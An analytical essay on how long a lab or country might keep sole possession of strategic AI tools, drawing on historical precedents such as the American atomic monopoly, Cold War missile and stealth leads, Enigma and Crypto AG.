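# How long a monopoly on strategic AI capabilities could last

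## What a monopoly on a strategic capability is and how to time it

A monopoly on a strategic capability is the period in which one holder has a working capability and no rival does. The holder may be a company, a country or an alliance, and the capability may be a weapon, a way of reading other people's codes or a source of information. For example, the United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. According to *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a study in the US Defense Department's archive, other powers usually respond to such an advantage by trying to match the technology or by accepting the shift in power. A rival that tries to match the technology, by its own research or by copying, is a follower, and the first follower to succeed ends the monopoly.

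A leading AI lab, or the government of its country, may one day be the only holder of AI tools for bargaining, forecasting and verifying agreements. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from a careers charity, warns that groups with such tools could gain illegitimate advantages and, in the extreme case, seize power. How much a holder could do depends largely on how long its monopoly lasts. It might complete one round of trade talks in a month, or a series of treaties in five years.

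The answer should therefore be a length of time, given as a range, partly because researchers disagree about whether leads tend to shrink or grow. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), describes two views. In one, rivals invest and imitate until an early lead wears away. In the other, a lead in AI pays for more hardware and better models, and so widens. Sytsma's simulations produced both outcomes, depending on the assumptions, so the range should have a long upper end. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The rest of the spread arises because two careful people can report different lengths for the same events if they time different things.

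### The tools and the models they would run on

An AI bargaining tool would negotiate on someone's behalf. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a design in which each party tells its own AI delegate what it wants. The delegates negotiate through a neutral mediating system that can receive confidential information without passing it on. Each party then gets a proposed deal and an explanation of the trade-offs. Forethought thinks people can already try this on small matters, but that the security needed for high-stakes talks does not exist yet.

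A forecasting tool would answer questions about the future with probabilities. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes a tool that would be as easy to use as a web search and give answers as good as those of a superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Related tools would work through the likely results of a planned action, or use public sources to analyse political actors' behaviour.

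A verification tool would check whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The proof is often in data that neither side wants to show, such as the records of a weapons laboratory. An AI inspector could examine the data and report only whether the party complies. This idea appears as automated arms inspection in Forethought's recorded conversation *AI for civilizational sanity*.

All three would probably run on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Such a model is a neural network, a mesh of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. In practice, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if outsiders can use it only through its developer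 or not at all.

Compute means the chips, software and data centres behind AI, and training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first and most compute-intensive stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This is roughly the minimum time a follower needs if it does all the work itself. A follower that steals the weights, or trains its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation), can skip some of that work.

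Researchers judge which models are ahead by scoring them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many of these into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers mostly cannot access, and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap considerably. Neither figure directly measures a strategic capability such as negotiating better trade terms.

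### Whose monopoly it is

Estimating how long a monopoly lasts requires first specifying who holds it. If the holder is one lab, any competitor can end the monopoly, even one in the same country. If the holder is a country, only a foreign rival can end it, and if the holder is an alliance, only a rival outside the alliance can. As long as the rules for when a monopoly starts and ends stay the same, defining the holder more broadly can never shorten the monopoly and often lengthens it.

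On 23 October 2026, for example, the Chinese lab Moonshot put its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that day that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored the model at 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was higher, at 58. By that one score, OpenAI and Google no longer had a lead over Moonshot, but Anthropic still did, and so did the United States if its labs are counted together.

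It makes sense to count a group as one holder only if the group can use the capabilities its members have. For example, a government does not hold a negotiating tool if the company that has it is unwilling to hand it over. Similarly, an alliance counts as several holders if its members don't share their best models with each other.

A monopoly ends when the fastest follower catches up, so an average over followers overstates its length. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. The 93-day lag is the relevant figure for estimating when the first open-weight follower arrives.

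### When the clock starts and stops

A monopoly's start can be the date the first version of the capability works, the date its holder first uses it seriously, or the date the public learns of it. To decide whether it works, analysts need a test fixed in advance, such as forecasts that match a superforecaster's over a hundred questions. Without one, they tend to choose whichever start date suits their argument.

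For AI, the date of the first working version is often the hardest to find. Developers can deploy a model internally long before they sell it, and Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know particularly little about such systems. A hidden lead is the time a capability exists inside an organisation before outsiders can use it or know of it.

Some hidden leads have become known afterwards. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris recalls that OpenAI finished the main training stage of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. The company kept o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Shlegeris thinks competition has since shortened these delays, and guesses that inside access is now worth about as much as seeing outsiders' information 2.5 months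 early. This is one well-connected person's guess about information useful for safety work, so it is weak evidence about hidden leads in general. The same post includes a case that is harder to time. Anthropic published test results for its model Mythos one month after putting it to internal use, but still withheld the model itself. Outsiders then knew of the capability but could not use it, so the lead continued even though it was no longer secret.

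Measuring a monopoly from the date the public learns of the capability leaves out the whole period when the holder had it in secret. Measuring from first use also leaves out some of the holder's lead, though less, but it may be the right choice for judging what the holder gained.

A monopoly can be timed to end when a rival first demonstrates the capability or when the rival deploys it, meaning uses it routinely in the settings that matter. Years can pass between the two. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers had proven the messenger-RNA technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived in late 2020. The comparison is loose, since nobody needed a COVID-19 vaccine before 2020, but a tool for diplomats may also go undeployed until someone wants it badly enough. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the choice of end date made little difference, because Moonshot sold access from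 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Between those dates, other governments could use the model only on Moonshot's terms.

Full parity, where the rival performs as well as the leader, is the most misleading endpoint for timing a monopoly, because the leader is usually advancing too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of a leader and a follower in AI. In the simplest version, the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. A monopoly measured until parity could then last forever, even though the follower keeps acquiring what the leader had some months before. If a monopoly is instead the time when no rival has a working capability, it ends when a rival's version first works, however far the leader has advanced by then.

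### Lag and usable monopoly

Lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. For one fixed level and the fastest follower, the lag is as long as the monopoly. But a lag can continue after a particular monopoly ends. A leader whose fastest follower stays six months behind loses each exclusive capability six months after gaining it, and may well have another by then. Measured lags also describe only the past. A four-month lag on the ECI means that today's open-weight models match the closed models of four months ago, but the date when they will match today's closed models can only be forecast.

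That forecast depends on what the leader does next, and Gan gives the algebra. The follower advances by its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up knowledge that spreads from the leader, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower draws level after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* = *δG* / *a*.

If the leader had kept moving at the follower's pace, the follower would have reached that same level after *G* / (*a* + *δG*) months, which is the lag. The catch-up time *T* is always longer than the lag, because the follower has less and less left to copy once the leader stops. Gan takes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of about twelve from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For both to hold, *u* must be about 3.9, which means that at the moment of the halt, roughly 80% of the follower's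 progress comes from the leader's knowledge.

Nobody has measured these numbers, and the result is sensitive to them. In the fuller version of the model, where AI speeds up research, a follower with as much compute as the leader and the same six-month lag catches up in 4.4 months. To forecast how long a monopoly will last, then, a forecaster has to know how the follower has been keeping up as well as how far behind it is.

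The usable part of a monopoly is the period in which the holder has enough of the capability, and enough skill with it, to gain from it. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state adopting a military innovation needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations. A foreign ministry with a new AI bargaining tool would have similar needs on a smaller scale. It would need chips to run the tool, negotiators who know when to trust its advice, and ministers willing to act on that advice.

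Forecasting tools may be hard to exploit. A commenter with experience in scenario planning objected to Forethought's article on these tools that much of the value of scenario planning comes from getting the relevant people to think about the future together. If so, an institution that only reads the tool's output could have it for months and gain little. If a rival can match a tool before its owner learns to use it, the owner never has a usable monopoly.

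### One set of events, three lengths

Suppose that in month 0 lab A, in country X, has a bargaining tool that beats professional negotiators in trials. In month 5 X's trade ministry starts using it in secret, and by month 8 the staff are good enough with it to win better terms. In month 9 lab B, another company in X, privately shows the ministry an equally good tool. A newspaper reveals all of this in month 10. In month 14 lab C, in rival country Y, demonstrates a tool that passes the same trials, and in month 20 Y's trade ministry starts using it in negotiations.

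| Holder | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | First working version (month 0) | Lab B's demonstration (month 9) | 9 months |
| Country X | First working version (month 0) | Country Y's deployment (month 20) | 20 months |
| Country X | Public knowledge (month 10) | Lab C's demonstration (month 14) | 4 months |

All three lengths are correct, and the longest is five times the shortest. Timed from the first working version to the first foreign one, X's monopoly lasted fourteen months. It was hidden from Y for ten of them, so a newspaper reader in Y would reasonably remember a monopoly of four months. The usable monopoly lasted six months, from month 8, when X's negotiators had learned the tool, to month 14. For another six months, Y had a working tool but had not yet used it in negotiations. An estimate of what X could have won in negotiations should include those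 months too, but a comparison with older monopolies should probably leave them out, unless the dates for the older cases also run to the rival's deployment.

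## Nuclear weapons and missiles: Cold War leads that closed within years

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted 49 months. It began on 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded a plutonium bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico, and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded a near copy in Kazakhstan. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

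Later Cold War leads in missiles, submarines and satellites lasted between four months and five years, counted from one side's first demonstration to the other's. The main exception was the lead in stealth aircraft, which lasted more than thirty years. The atomic bomb is probably the most useful case, because historians can describe in some detail how the Soviet Union caught up and what the United States could do in the meantime.

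### How the Soviet Union caught up

An atomic bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which is very hard to separate from natural uranium, or plutonium, which forms in a nuclear reactor. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb project, says that two Soviet physicists had worked out by 1941 that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. The German invasion stopped that work, and the project that replaced it stayed small. In May 1945 its leaders were still asking for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory.

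On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made building the bomb the state's highest priority. The Soviet Union tested one four years and nine days later. The lag was therefore almost exactly the time it took to build a bomb after that decision. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the United States made its own major commitment in September 1942, so it took just under three years. The Soviet Union took longer even though it had the American design.

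Hiroshima mattered so much because it removed a doubt that had kept governments cautious, which was whether a bomb project would succeed. Ord compares such a project to an auction in which every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins anything. A country that spent too little would lose its money and get no bomb, and nobody knew how much was enough. After Hiroshima, Stalin knew that the spending would produce a bomb. He had already had much of the technical evidence for years. A British report of July 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, reached Moscow that autumn through a spy. Nobody acted on it, partly because German armies were approaching the city and partly because Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Hiding a new capability also denies rivals the proof that it can be built, which may delay them more than withholding any technical detail.

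The US government then published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered the separation of uranium, the building of reactors and the production of plutonium, but left out the design of the plutonium bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. Ord thinks the report would have helped most countries greatly but the Soviet Union rather little, since its spies had already supplied much of the content. The report did confirm that the spies were reliable. It also accidentally drew Soviet attention to reactor poisoning, in which waste products absorb the neutrons that keep a reactor running. The editors cut a sentence about it from the second printing, and Soviet readers who compared the two printings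 line by line noticed the omission.

Spies helped the Soviets in two main ways. In 1943, stolen information showed that reactors could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium suitable for a bomb. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium was evenly mixed with the material that slows the neutrons, and had wrongly concluded that every reactor needed enriched uranium. Spies also helped with the bomb's design. Reactor plutonium tends to start its chain reaction too early, so a bomb must squeeze it together very fast with shaped explosives, a method called implosion. The Soviets had no plutonium to experiment on, so they could not have discovered this problem themselves at the time. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told them about it, and in October 1945 he gave them a very detailed description of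 the bomb.

Ord lists half a dozen sources besides Fuchs inside the British and American projects, and one Soviet estimate put the total material obtained at 10,000 typed pages. Historians are still identifying more sources. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported that historians had identified Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946.

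### How much time the spies saved

Ord reports a common estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building the bomb. Burr (2009), editor of a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test, takes the same figure from Holloway's book. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, puts the saving at 18 months or more. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book, says that without any intelligence the Soviet Union would probably have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, which implies a delay of 16 to 40 months.

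Without the spies, then, the monopoly would probably have lasted five or six years, and at most about seven and a half. These estimates can't be tested directly. They gain some support from the Soviet Union's test in September 1951 of a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, although the team had by then learned a lot from building the copy. A reviewer for the CIA called the 1949 test the direct result of Soviet infiltration. That is fair about the date and the design, but too strong if it means that the Soviets could not have built a bomb alone.

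A full description of the bomb saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. Fuchs's account of October 1945 reached Moscow 46 months before the test, but most of that time went on obtaining uranium and turning it into plutonium, and knowing the design could not supply either material. Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. A search party had found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, estimated that the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

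Kurchatov had at first promised a Soviet bomb in 1947, but the first plutonium reactor ran into trouble and had to shut down for a long period. The Soviets finished two years behind their own schedule, though Americans thought they had been astonishingly quick.

Stolen model weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a design for one, so the history of the bomb is a poor guide to the theft of AI models in this respect.

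### The forecast of mid-1953

A joint US intelligence estimate dated 1 July 1949 gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 59 days later, about ten months before the earliest date and 46 months before the most probable one. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 forecast in a new paper. Burr notes that President Truman announced the Soviet bomb three days later.

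The agencies' first estimate, in October 1946, had been less precise but more accurate than those they made over the next three years. It gave a range of 1950 to 1953 (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). By December 1947 the analysts doubted that a bomb was possible before 1953, and by July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the country had too little usable ore. A chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tonnes of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Calcium of that quality is useful for extracting uranium metal, and the United States made only three to five tonnes of calcium a year. The analysts calculated that the shipments could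 support the production of 60 tonnes of uranium metal a month. They decided that this was impossible because the known reserves could not supply it, and they did not revise their estimate of the reserves.

US analysts were also looking for the wrong kind of reactor. State Department cover notes on the July 1949 estimate describe definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, one of the materials that can slow neutrons in a reactor. According to the notes, the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they used only heavy water. The notes mention no evidence of suitable graphite, the main alternative. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the Soviets had in fact chosen graphite.

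The analysts had also based their timetable on the American project. Steury points out that this ignored the help the Soviets got from spies, published information, German scientists and knowing that a bomb would work, all of which make a follower faster than a leader. The analysts could just as easily have predicted a Soviet bomb too early by overlooking that the Soviet Union had far less uranium and had just lost more than 26 million people in the war. The best early guess came from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists in charge of American war research, who warned in September 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years.

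Fay (2014) objects that historians judge these documents unfairly, because intelligence estimates are not meant to be predictions. This is a reasonable defence of the mid-1953 date, which was only the analysts' best guess. It is a weaker defence of the earliest date, mid-1950, which readers would naturally have taken as a limit.

The United States could easily have gone on believing in its monopoly after losing it, because the Soviets kept their first atomic test secret. A US weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust five days after the test, on 3 September 1949, only because the Air Force had begun regular detection flights that spring. A rival's AI tool may leave no comparable physical trace, so a holder could wrongly believe it still had a monopoly for much longer than five days.

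### How much of the four years was usable

The United States had very few bombs for most of the period, according to the official figures in Department of Energy (1993).

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Total explosive power (megatons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Other counts are higher. Carnegie Quarterly gives 56 bombs for 1948, which matches the official figure before subtracting the six bombs the government retired that year. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the NRDC, an American environmental group, estimates 32 for 1947 and 110 for 1948. The official numbers are better to use, but by any of these counts the stock was small until the last year or so of the monopoly.

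Even these figures overstate US capability in the early years, because the bombs in the stockpile were not always usable. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that Truman was visibly shocked on 3 April 1947 when the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the programme, told him how many bombs there were. None of them was assembled, the civilian teams that knew how to assemble them had broken up, and the military had not finished training replacements. The reactors that made the plutonium were also in poor shape. By 1948 the Air Force still had only about thirty bombers modified to carry the weapon. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, production of the first mass-produced bomb began only in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

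How much of the monopoly was usable depends on what the bomb was for. Against Japan, which was already losing the war, two bombs were enough, and the United States used them within a month of Trinity. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) gives a contemporary estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. The stockpile did not reach that number until 1951, after the monopoly had ended, so the monopoly was never usable for this purpose. If fifty bombs would have made a threat believable, the usable monopoly began sometime in 1948 and lasted perhaps a year. The fifty-bomb threshold is arbitrary, but any plausible threshold above a dozen or so bombs excludes the first two and a half years of the monopoly.

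The bomb might still have been useful in negotiations, where a threat can work without being carried out, but there is little evidence that it was. Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's finding that the US government never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. Stalin expected pressure and told his negotiators to be tougher so that nobody would think the bomb had frightened them. He also knew from Fuchs roughly how few bombs the US had. In June 1948, while the US still had its monopoly, he blockaded West Berlin. He might have gone further against a country without the bomb. But a rival who knows that the holder of a capability cannot yet do much with it will not concede much.

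The largest American advantage came after the monopoly had ended. Burr writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Meanwhile, the US stockpile grew from 438 bombs in 1951 to more than 800 in 1952. Measured until the Soviet Union had a usable force, the American lead lasted more than six years, and the last two were by far the most valuable. But the first Soviet test changed behaviour at once. It led Washington to plan a huge increase in military spending and made Stalin more confident about supporting North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

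The wait between the first working version and a useful supply should be shorter for AI tools than for nuclear weapons, since software can be copied in minutes. But a holder without trained staff would still be unable to use them, much as the United States in 1947 lacked the teams to assemble its bombs.

### Later leads, and how many of them changed hands

The table below counts from each side's first successful demonstration.

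| Capability | First holder | First follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, 16 July 1945 | USSR, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Thermonuclear bomb, if the 1953 Soviet test counts | US, 1 November 1952 | USSR, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Thermonuclear bomb, two-stage design only | US, 1 November 1952 | USSR, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Nuclear-powered submarine under way | US, 17 January 1955 | USSR, 4 July 1958 | 42 months |
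| Ballistic missile fired from a submarine | USSR, 16 September 1955 | US, 20 July 1960 | 58 months |
| Intercontinental missile flown to full range | USSR, 21 August 1957 | US, 28 November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite in orbit | USSR, 4 October 1957 | US, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 16 August 1968 | USSR, August 1973 | 60 months |
| Stealth aircraft | US, 1 December 1977 | Russia, 29 January 2010 | 32 years |

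A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses an atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse, which can release far more energy. The United States first did this on a large scale in November 1952, with a device the size of a small building that no aircraft could carry. The Soviet device of August 1953 was small enough to drop, but its layers of fusion fuel around an atomic core limited how powerful the design could become. Ord notes that most of its energy came from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, as in an ordinary atomic bomb. In November 1955 the Soviets tested a true two-stage bomb, in which radiation from one explosion compresses a separate fusion stage. This design has no obvious upper limit on its yield.

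The CIA's historians used the 1953 date and so described the Soviets as only nine months behind. The longer lag of 37 months is a fairer measure because it compares the same kind of bomb on both sides. If partial fusion is enough, the American date should arguably be earlier too, since US scientists had burned a small amount of fusion fuel in a test in May 1951. That would make the lag 27 months. Even the 37-month measure does not account for how the bombs were delivered. The Soviets dropped their 1955 bomb from an aircraft, and the United States did not drop a thermonuclear bomb that way until May 1956, although it already had emergency versions that its bombers could carry.

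Spies seem to have played a much smaller part this time. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, before the Americans found the two-stage design, and Holloway credits Soviet scientists with developing thermonuclear weapons independently. Yet the gap was shorter than for the atomic bomb, which shows that an established follower without stolen plans can catch up faster than a new one that has them. By 1952 the Soviet Union had the laboratories, reactors and trained people it had lacked in 1945, so it could start on the next weapon almost at once.

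Which country led in intercontinental missiles depends on whether the lead is dated from the first full-range flight or from entry into service. The Soviet R-7 rocket flew to full range 15 months before the American Atlas did, but Atlas was ready for use first. It entered service in September 1959 and the R-7 in January 1960, which is why Ord dates the American intercontinental missile to 1959 and the Soviet one to 1960. The R-7 was enormous because its designers had planned for a very heavy early warhead, while American engineers had waited for lighter warheads and could make a smaller missile. The R-7 also took many hours to prepare, and the Soviet Union built only a few launch sites.

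After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American politicians warned of a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In February 1960 US intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, using photographs from reconnaissance satellites, it cut its count to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably in single figures. The gap actually favoured the United States, which had more than 150 such missiles by the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, compared with the Soviet Union's few dozen. In 1949 US intelligence had predicted the first Soviet atomic bomb nearly four years too late, and a decade later it overestimated the Soviet missile force at least tenfold, so the first error would not have helped an observer predict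 the direction of the second.

Sputnik gave the Soviet Union a lead of only four months. The United States could probably have launched first. In September 1956, a US Army rocket with a dummy top stage flew high and fast enough to suggest that a live stage would have reached orbit, but the government had given the satellite job to a different team. A short lag like this is weak evidence of how hard the technology was to copy, because the follower had nearly finished its own version when the leader succeeded.

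The Soviets were also first to fire a ballistic missile from a submarine, by almost five years, but their missile had a range of about 150 kilometres and the submarine had to surface to launch it. The American Polaris missile of 1960 could be launched from under water and had a range of about 2,200 kilometres, and a nuclear-powered submarine carried sixteen of them. The Soviet Union had no submarine of comparable power until late 1967, so the United States led for seven years in the capability that mattered most for deterrence.

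The United States led in multiple-warhead missiles for about five years and may have come to regret introducing them. It began deploying these missiles, each able to attack several targets, in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed around 1975. Soviet missiles were larger and could lift more warheads, up to ten on the largest land-based type compared with three on the American Minuteman. By the late 1970s many American strategists worried that the technology had made their own missiles easier to destroy. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

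### Why stealth lasted for decades

A stealth aircraft's shape and coatings reflect very little energy back to a radar, so defenders detect it late or not at all. An American demonstrator called Have Blue first flew on 1 December 1977, and the F-117 attack aircraft that grew out of it entered service in October 1983. Russia first flew a prototype stealth fighter in January 2010, about 32 years after Have Blue, and China did so in January 2011. Some analysts doubt that the Russian aircraft is stealthy enough to count, and leaving it out lengthens the gap to about 33 years. The gap between entries into service is similar, at about 34 years from the F-117 to the Chinese fighter in 2017.

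Secrecy explains the early part of the lead. The US government did not admit that the F-117 existed until November 1988, almost eleven years after Have Blue's first flight. Basic science was hardly a barrier. Lockheed's engineers predicted radar reflections using mathematics that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published openly in Moscow in 1962, before the US program began. The US Air Force translated his work in 1971.

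Turning the theory into an aircraft was much harder. It took large computer calculations, new materials, and very exact manufacturing, because a badly fitted panel could spoil the stealth effect. Maintenance crews also had to learn skills for looking after the coatings that are hard to learn from stolen documents. In March 1999 Serbian forces shot down an F-117, and Russian specialists reportedly examined the wreckage. Russia did not fly a stealth fighter of its own until more than ten years later. This fits Horowitz's point about how much a state needs in order to adopt a military innovation.

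The difficulty is only part of the explanation, because for much of this period nobody was trying very hard. The Soviet Union had spent its money on missiles and radars to defend against aircraft, and it had less need for a bomber that could evade defences. Its collapse in 1991 removed the fastest follower, and Russia could not afford a large new programme in the 1990s. China began serious work only towards the end of that decade.

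The Chinese dates give only a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. China took about thirteen years from the start of its serious effort to the first flight of a stealth aircraft, more than three times as long as the Soviet Union took to test an atomic bomb after Hiroshima. So stealth was probably harder to match, or at least China treated it as less urgent. The other twenty years or so of the American lead passed before China made a serious effort. If a rival had given stealth the priority that Stalin gave the bomb, the lead would probably have been much shorter than three decades, though still long by Cold War standards.

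## Codebreaking: leads that last while they stay secret

A country that can read a rival's encrypted messages can lose its monopoly in two ways. Someone else may find the same method, or the target may notice the leak, or become worried enough, and switch to a better system that nobody can read. The monopoly lasts until one of these happens.

A government that learns that someone is reading its telegrams can change its ciphers within months, so codebreaking leads depend much more on secrecy than the American lead in atomic bombs did. The Soviet Union could not disable American bombs by learning about them, and could end that lead only by building its own. This dependence on secrecy makes codebreaking leads vary more in length than leads in most Cold War weapons, from eight months to almost half a century.

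### Enigma

German forces encrypted their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. It replaced each letter with another by passing a current through wired wheels, called rotors, which turned as the operator typed. In December 1932 Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the army's version, using documents that a German cipher official had sold to French intelligence.

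Poland read German messages for about six years. In December 1938 the German army gave its operators two extra rotors to choose from, which multiplied the possible arrangements by ten, and the Poles did not have enough equipment to keep up. Germany was improving its machine and had not discovered the break, so a codebreaking lead can end when the target upgrades its system, even if the target suspects nothing.

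In July 1939, five weeks before the German invasion, the Poles showed their methods to Britain and France. Both countries had seen the stolen documents years earlier, but neither had broken the military machine in the more than six years since the Poles did. By sharing, Poland turned its monopoly into one held by an alliance that had the resources to continue the work.

From about June 1941, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park regularly read the messages of German submarines in the Atlantic, and the navy steered convoys around the submarines. On 1 February 1942 those submarines began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor. Britain could not read their messages again until 13 December, after sailors had recovered codebooks from a sinking submarine. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had suspected a leak several times and tightened security even though his investigators kept concluding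 that Enigma was safe.

Most of the world learned of the British work in 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. Earlier accounts in Polish and French had attracted little notice elsewhere. The secret lasted about 42 years, but the first unbroken spell of reading the Atlantic submarines' messages lasted only eight months. The shorter spells are probably the better precedent for AI, because a secret about a system that nobody can read, or that nobody uses any more, gives its holder very little advantage.

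### Soviet ciphers and Crypto AG

After the war, American and British codebreakers learned to read several Soviet military and police ciphers, and could do so for roughly two years. During 1948 the Soviet Union replaced one system after another. American codebreakers came to call 29 October, when it replaced the last important ones, Black Friday. The most likely cause was William Weisband, a linguist in the US Army's codebreaking agency who was working for Soviet intelligence, although a planned overhaul of Soviet security may have contributed. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States could read very little high-level Soviet traffic.

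The new ciphers did not protect old messages. During the war a Soviet agency had printed some pages of its one-time pads twice. A one-time pad is a list of random numbers that makes a message unbreakable if nobody uses the list again. American codebreakers had recorded thousands of messages encrypted with the duplicate pages, and worked on them until 1980. One led them to Klaus Fuchs in 1949. Moscow knew about the project from its spies, but could not take back the messages it had already sent.

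The same problem affects encrypted data today. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later. Replacing the encryption later will not protect messages that have already been stored.

The longest lead came from selling targets their cipher machines. Over the years, more than 120 governments bought machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought the company and arranged for many of its machines to have weaknesses they could exploit. The Germans sold their share in 1993, and the CIA kept control until 2018. Journalists at the *Washington Post* and two European broadcasters revealed the full story in February 2020.

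Customers had plenty of warning. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, who knew nothing of the arrangement, and held him for nine months. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. Many governments went on buying them, perhaps because they had no proof and no supplier they trusted more. But the Soviet Union and China were never customers, so this 48-year lead did not cover the United States' two most important rivals.

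### How long rediscovery took

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key, and most secure internet connections depend on it. James Ellis, at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, described the idea in January 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. Outside government, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in November 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks in April 1977. GCHQ was ahead by almost seven years on the idea and 41 months on the method.

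GCHQ gained little from this lead. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and the agency had other ways to distribute keys. It did not admit to the work until December 1997, by which time the MIT method, called RSA, was in use around the world.

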